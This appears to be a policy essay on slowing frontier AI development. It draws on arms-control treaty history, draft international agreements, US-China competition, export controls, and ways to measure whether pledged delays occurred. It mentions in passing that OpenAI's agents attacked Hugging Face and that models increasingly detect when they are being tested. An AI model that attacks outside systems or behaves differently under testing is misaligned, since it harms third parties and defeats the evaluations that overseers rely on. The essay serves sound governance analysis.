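The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. The treaty came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet government helped draft the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

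American intelligence suspected a weapons accident soon after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk but could not prove it. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons program and did not make other states safer. States later spent years negotiating inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheating and would learn drug companies' secrets. AI developers would raise the same objection to inspections.

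The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was more successful at first. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles while observing each other. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where the Soviet Union still made a permitted missile with a first stage much like that of a banned one. They could X-ray what left the factory to tell the two apart. These inspections are the part of the treaty most worth copying, because permitted and forbidden uses of an AI chip also look alike from outside.

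Inspections under that treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The end of inspections does not fully explain the treaty's collapse, since relations had also worsened. But an AI agreement should keep its inspectors for as long as the limit lasts.

Missiles are easier to control than AI in several ways. They have one purpose and inspectors can count them, while the same chip can be used to design a drug or train a dangerous model. A thief can also copy a trained model, which is impossible with a missile. Finally, a new training method can make every existing chip more dangerous, whereas better missile research did not increase the power of missiles that inspectors had already counted.

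Frontier AI training is easier to monitor than biological weapons work, because it still can't be done in an ordinary building, while a germ laboratory can fit in one. The missile treaty is therefore a fair guide to limits on very large data centres. The biological weapons treaty is a closer but more discouraging comparison for limits on research into better methods, which a small team can do with modest equipment.

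### Proposals for an agreement

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main terms:

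- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or put more than 10²³ into further training of an existing one. Smaller runs above 10²² need monitoring.
- Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
- Members track chips from the factory and check how their owners use them. They may take escalating action against a serious violator.

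The training limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. People could keep using current models, but no developer could train a new one on that scale. The limit on chips follows from the limit on training, since 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

The main justification for the low limits is that they leave a margin for better methods. They also make the agreement intrusive, because inspectors would have to track clusters that many universities and small companies own. The ban on research is harder still to enforce, since a useful idea can be shared in an email. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement and that advances in AI methods could weaken it.

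The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed its own negotiated slowdown, called Plan A. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes a sequence in which the United States would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a deal, either Plan A or the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would turn to Plan B and resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while working to slow China down.

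*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier developers, asks for much less. It seeks government support for developing pacing tools and sets no limit on compute or capability. A government could agree to this without slowing anything, so the request is easy to accept, even insincerely. Its strength is its timing, because methods for checking what chips compute will take years to develop, and governments that wait for a crisis before starting would have to negotiate without them.

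### How long the American lead is

Amodei wants the United States to slow down without letting China get ahead, which is partly why he rejects a full pause. He proposes that the US seek safety agreements with China but keep its controls on chip exports, which help preserve the lead that lets it slow down without being overtaken. The US could begin without anyone else's consent, and it would lose little if China cheated on an agreement or never signed one.

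The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. With a seven-month lead, American developers could accept those delays and stay ahead. But in September Amodei had written of the benefits of an extra year or two for alignment research, and a delay that long would exceed the lead unless China also slowed down or export controls lengthened the lead.

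Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States needs a deal with China whatever it does at home. Pausing before the talks would be a sacrifice, so China might believe the United States was serious. A pause would also keep the Americans from building a dangerous system while they negotiated.

Negotiations could outlast the American lead over China. Talks on the missile treaty began in 1981 and took six years. If the United States paused completely and China kept going, the Americans would have about seven months to find out whether a deal was possible. They could reduce this risk by pausing for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and renewing the pause only if China accepted a first inspection. A short pause is a weaker signal, but a president is more likely to agree to it.

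Trump and his officials oppose any slowing of AI development. Bessent argued in November that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). This is a reasonable argument against one-sided restraint. A country with the best models can find and repair weaknesses in its software before an enemy with weaker models exploits them, and nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped. Delay would also postpone new medicines and economic growth.

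The argument for staying ahead of China covers only attacks by other countries. Frudd quotes Bessent as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models (the administration calls AI "SI", for superintelligence). But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and staying ahead of China would not have stopped them. Trump leaves some room for a deal. After the Shenzhen summit, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

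Much of this dispute depends on three things nobody knows well: how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, how long the American lead will last, and whether China would keep an agreement that inspectors could check. If safety needs only a few more months, Amodei's plan is enough. If it needs ten years, no country's lead will last long enough, and the case for seeking a deal is strong even if the chance of getting one is small. The government could learn something about whether China would keep an agreement, with little effort, by proposing a trial inspection of one data centre in each country.

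### How export controls help and hurt

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Developers with fewer chips take longer to train each model, so the controls can lengthen the American lead and give researchers more time to work on safety. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) relays reports that the latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models.

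WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes how Chinese companies had got around the earlier controls by renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China.

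The controls also give China a reason to race. Its commerce ministry says the restrictions are meant to suppress China's AI development (The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). A government that believes this will suspect that any American offer of a joint slowdown has the same purpose. The new rule came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and their countries' trade truce expires in January. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind and desperate to win may deploy a dangerous system early. A control that leaves China further behind could therefore both slow it down and lead it to take more risks.

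In the longer run, the controls may also make an agreement harder to verify. Anews reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed and that DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. Inspectors can count Nvidia's chips from the company's sales records, and Nvidia could build location checks into them. Neither would be possible with Chinese chips unless Beijing let inspectors into its factories. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, so American controls may still work for some time. But each year of controls gives China more reason to close the gap.

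Supporters answer that the controls give the United States something to trade. For example, it could license 500,000 chips a year to China on condition that they stay in declared data centres, report their location and remain open to inspection. If more than 1 percent went missing, the next year's licences would stop. Both sides would gain experience with inspections before having to rely on them to verify a limit on AI development. But the offer would have to include chips that Chinese companies want. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip they can already buy under licence, and TechRadar reports that they have ordered few. Trump has suggested that he might allow sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, but by then China may have less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for them.

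## How to tell whether a measure slowed the race

Judging whether a measure slowed the race requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done without it. Otherwise, when a model is released late, supporters of a pledge can credit the pledge, and critics can reply that the model wasn't ready. The comparison is hard because developers keep most of the relevant dates secret, and because AI progress comes in jumps, so months can pass without a new record even when nobody is holding back.

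### Five steps

1. State what the measure should change, by how much and for whom. A speed limit should lengthen the time between generations of models, while a safety floor should lead to more testing and may not slow anything.
2. Fix a baseline from before developers expected the measure.
3. Choose the indicators, and decide what would count as failure, before looking at the results.
4. Estimate what would have happened anyway, if possible by looking at developers outside the measure.
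5. Check whether the work moved to another developer, another country or another stage of development.

A bad baseline can reverse the result. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity (lower is better) of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Suppose a pledge in September had halved the newer rate to 0.078. An analyst who used 2022 to 2025 as the baseline would see progress at more than three times its earlier speed and conclude that the pledge had failed.

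Choosing indicators in advance matters because some will move by chance. If an analyst checks five unrelated indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent.

Developers that didn't take part in a measure help to show what would have happened without it. Suppose signatories' average testing time rises from six weeks to ten after a pledge, while other developers' rises from six to nine. Something else, such as a frightening accident, probably explains three of the four extra weeks, so the pledge added about one. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders may copy the signatories or take advantage of their restraint.

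Chip deliveries can help show whether AI development is moving abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If an American slowdown were pushing development to China, China's share of new chips should rise, though export controls might hide the effect.

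### How each indicator can mislead

The time between releases is easy to measure, but it depends on how a company packages its products. Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but these completed a product range and are not evidence of three major advances in nine days. Releases also come long after the decisions behind them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but the model's knowledge ends in June, so the company had probably planned it well before Amodei's September essay.

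A shrinking gap between the leader and its followers can mean that the leader is taking more care or that a follower is taking less. The gap also depends on the subject being tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind it on software engineering. A change of leader is even weaker evidence of a slowdown, because the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

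Testing time is closer to what a safety floor should change, but a company can make testing last six weeks by assigning only two people to it. It might also use AI to run the same tests in half the time, in which case the shorter period would not mean less care. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, covers biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement tests, but a list of tests does not show outsiders how long each one took or whether a bad result would have delayed the release. Longer testing is also less useful if a model can tell it is being tested, which OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* predicts will become more common.

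The number of people working on safety is a useful indicator, but it becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September. Growth picked up after the attack on Hugging Face in July, so most of it cannot be due to Amodei's essay in September. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. A company could therefore move people to safety while using most of its AI labour to improve capabilities.

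The same figures for computing power can support opposite conclusions. If a developer doubles its total computing power and cuts the share for safety research from 10 to 8 percent, safety research gets 60 percent more than before. But everything else gets 104 percent more, so safety research falls further behind.

The slope of a capability index avoids some of these problems because the index measures what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale (Epoch AI). But performance on benchmarks may not match performance at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal data show much slower progress on real research tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks predict. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that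 matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly. Felstead notes that no laboratory paused.

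In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not announcing a change of plan, though his statement sounded like partial compliance. In May Google said that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

The letter stated clearly what should change and for how long, which many later pledges did not. But there was no baseline for judging its effect, because outsiders didn't know which training runs the developers had planned for those six months.

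An analyst who looked only at the capability record would have wrongly concluded that the letter slowed the race. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year, longer than the pause the letter had requested, because rivals needed that long to catch up. At least one of them was training a competing model during the supposed pause.

The letter's failure is good evidence that a public request, without commitments or checks, does not stop large training runs. It is not evidence against a conditional agreement, because nobody offered the developers one. Felstead thinks the letter failed because no developer could be confident that the others would follow. But some developers may have thought a pause was pointless, as Amodei later argued. The institute could have separated these explanations by asking each company whether it would stop if inspectors confirmed that all the others had.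 A yes would have meant that fear of its rivals was holding the company back.

It is also hard to tell whether the letter influenced governments. Britain held the first AI safety summit that November, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity had already drawn politicians' attention to AI.

### The twelve weeks after 12 September 2026

Amodei's September essay asked for slower gains in capability, so the twelve weeks from 12 September to 5 December are a natural period to examine. Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported the announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI's system card and Epoch's newsletter give the dates for GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. The other dates come from TecAdmin, which took them from the companies' pages.

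| Developer | Main releases | Work held back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September); Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Pretraining of its next model; general release of some newer models |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November) | Training of its most capable models, from late September; release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September), Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (12 November) and Neon (18 November) | No comparable delay announced |
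| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (16 November) | No comparable delay announced |

The releases give no sign of a slowdown. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November. GPT-6.2 Astra came less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI had shelved the version in between. Tech Trenches similarly notes that Anthropic kept releasing products while it delayed a training run.

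But these releases are a poor test of Amodei's proposal, because the models were probably far along when he published it. The effect of Anthropic's six-week delay will appear later. If the delayed model starts pretraining in January and reaches customers about as long afterward as Fable 5.2 did after its training data cutoff, it will come out around June 2027.

The work that developers held back is better evidence that they sometimes accept a delay. But OpenAI's delays followed accidents and failed tests, and would probably have happened even if Amodei had written nothing.

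Anthropic chose to delay, so what it did with the time matters more. According to UA.News, the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers. Those are real results if the claims are accurate. To judge how much the delay contributed, outsiders would need to know how fast Anthropic was fixing vulnerabilities before the delay and how many serious ones remain.

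It is too early to say whether Anthropic's delay caused displacement, with other developers speeding up as Anthropic slowed down. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was nearer the frontier than at any time since February. Anthropic announced its delay five weeks later, so Google's gain cannot have been a response to it. Displacement will be more plausible if Google or Alibaba takes the lead in 2027 while Anthropic is still waiting.

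### What the capability index can detect

Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-week delay by every leading developer would leave the index 1.6 points below the trend (14 × 6/52). A delay by Anthropic alone would lower the highest score on the index only if Anthropic would otherwise have set it.

When Amodei published his essay, GPT-6 Astra held the record, with a score of 169 by Epoch's November figures. Fable 5.2 then scored 174, so a single release raised the record by 5 points in the twelve weeks, a gain that would take about four months on trend. Taken at face value, this gain suggests that progress sped up after Amodei asked for it to slow down, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that the new score is "just one data point".

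The choice of figures can change the result by as much as a real slowdown would. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, not 169. Combining that figure with Fable 5.2's score from November would give a gain of 8 points instead of 5. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that may account for part of the difference. The method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Starting the count two weeks earlier would also add 2 points, because in Lee's figures GPT-6 Astra had raised the record by that much nine days before the essay.

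Suppose a single reading typically differs from the underlying trend by 2 points. Chance alone would then typically make two readings differ by 2.8 points. An analyst would need a shortfall of about twice that, or 5.5 points, to be 95 percent confident that it was not chance.

| Slowdown across all leading developers | Shortfall after twelve weeks | Time needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.3 points | Almost 4 years |
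| 25 percent | 0.8 points | About 19 months |
| 50 percent | 1.6 points | About 9 months |
| Complete stop | 3.2 points | Almost 5 months |

On these assumptions, twelve weeks are too short to show even a complete stop. Even without a pause, OpenAI's o1 held the index's record for just over three months. If readings differed from the trend by only 1 point, the times in the table would halve. Twelve weeks would then be just long enough to confirm a complete stop, but a 50 percent slowdown would still take more than four months to detect.

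A single six-week delay is harder to detect because the shortfall never grows beyond 1.6 points. On the same assumptions, to detect it an analyst would have to average about 12 record-setting models from before the delay and 12 from after it. A new record-setting model appears about every seven weeks, so collecting that many would take more than three years. The trend would also have to stay constant apart from the delay, which is unlikely given that it already sped up in late 2024.

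A second index does not solve the problem, because it also shows a large jump from a single release. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on that index.

Log-perplexity could reveal a slowdown sooner, because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, a six-week delay would amount to a difference of about 0.018. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved by this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the steep recent fall in log-perplexity may be an artefact of measurement. Outsiders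 cannot yet compare developers this way, because no other company has released similar figures (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*).

### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders could tell much sooner whether AI development had slowed if developers published a record of each large training run. Without these records, people have to infer a slowdown from finished models.

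| Information | What it would let outsiders check |
|---|---|
| Planned and actual start and end dates of training | Whether a delay happened and how long it lasted |
| Start and end of safety testing, hours of work and the version tested | Whether the developer cut tests when a rival was close |
| The reason for each delay, written down when the developer decides on it | Whether safety caused the delay |
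| Computing power and staff for capability and safety work, with common definitions | Whether people and chips moved to safety or to another kind of capability research |
| Dates of first internal use and of release | Whether the developer kept using a model that it withheld from the public |

A record of the developer's planned and actual dates would be enough to detect a six-week delay, without years of index scores. The developer would need to have set the planned date before it had any reason to exaggerate the delay.

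Rivals could exploit a plan published in advance, so a developer could instead give its plan to an outside evaluator and publish it after releasing the model. If the developer changed the plan, the evaluator would keep both versions.

Developers can publish more than they usually do. OpenAI released its log-perplexity figures even though they help competitors see where it stands, and it wants the law to require companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic has been more guarded. According to Tech Trenches, it let METR study its progress from August to October but removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative.

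The reason for a delay is the easiest item to distort. A developer that is waiting for chips or repairing a failed training run could describe the lost weeks as a safety measure. An evaluator could check the stated reason by asking whether the chips were ready on the planned date, which safety standard the model had failed to meet, and whether training began soon after it met that standard.
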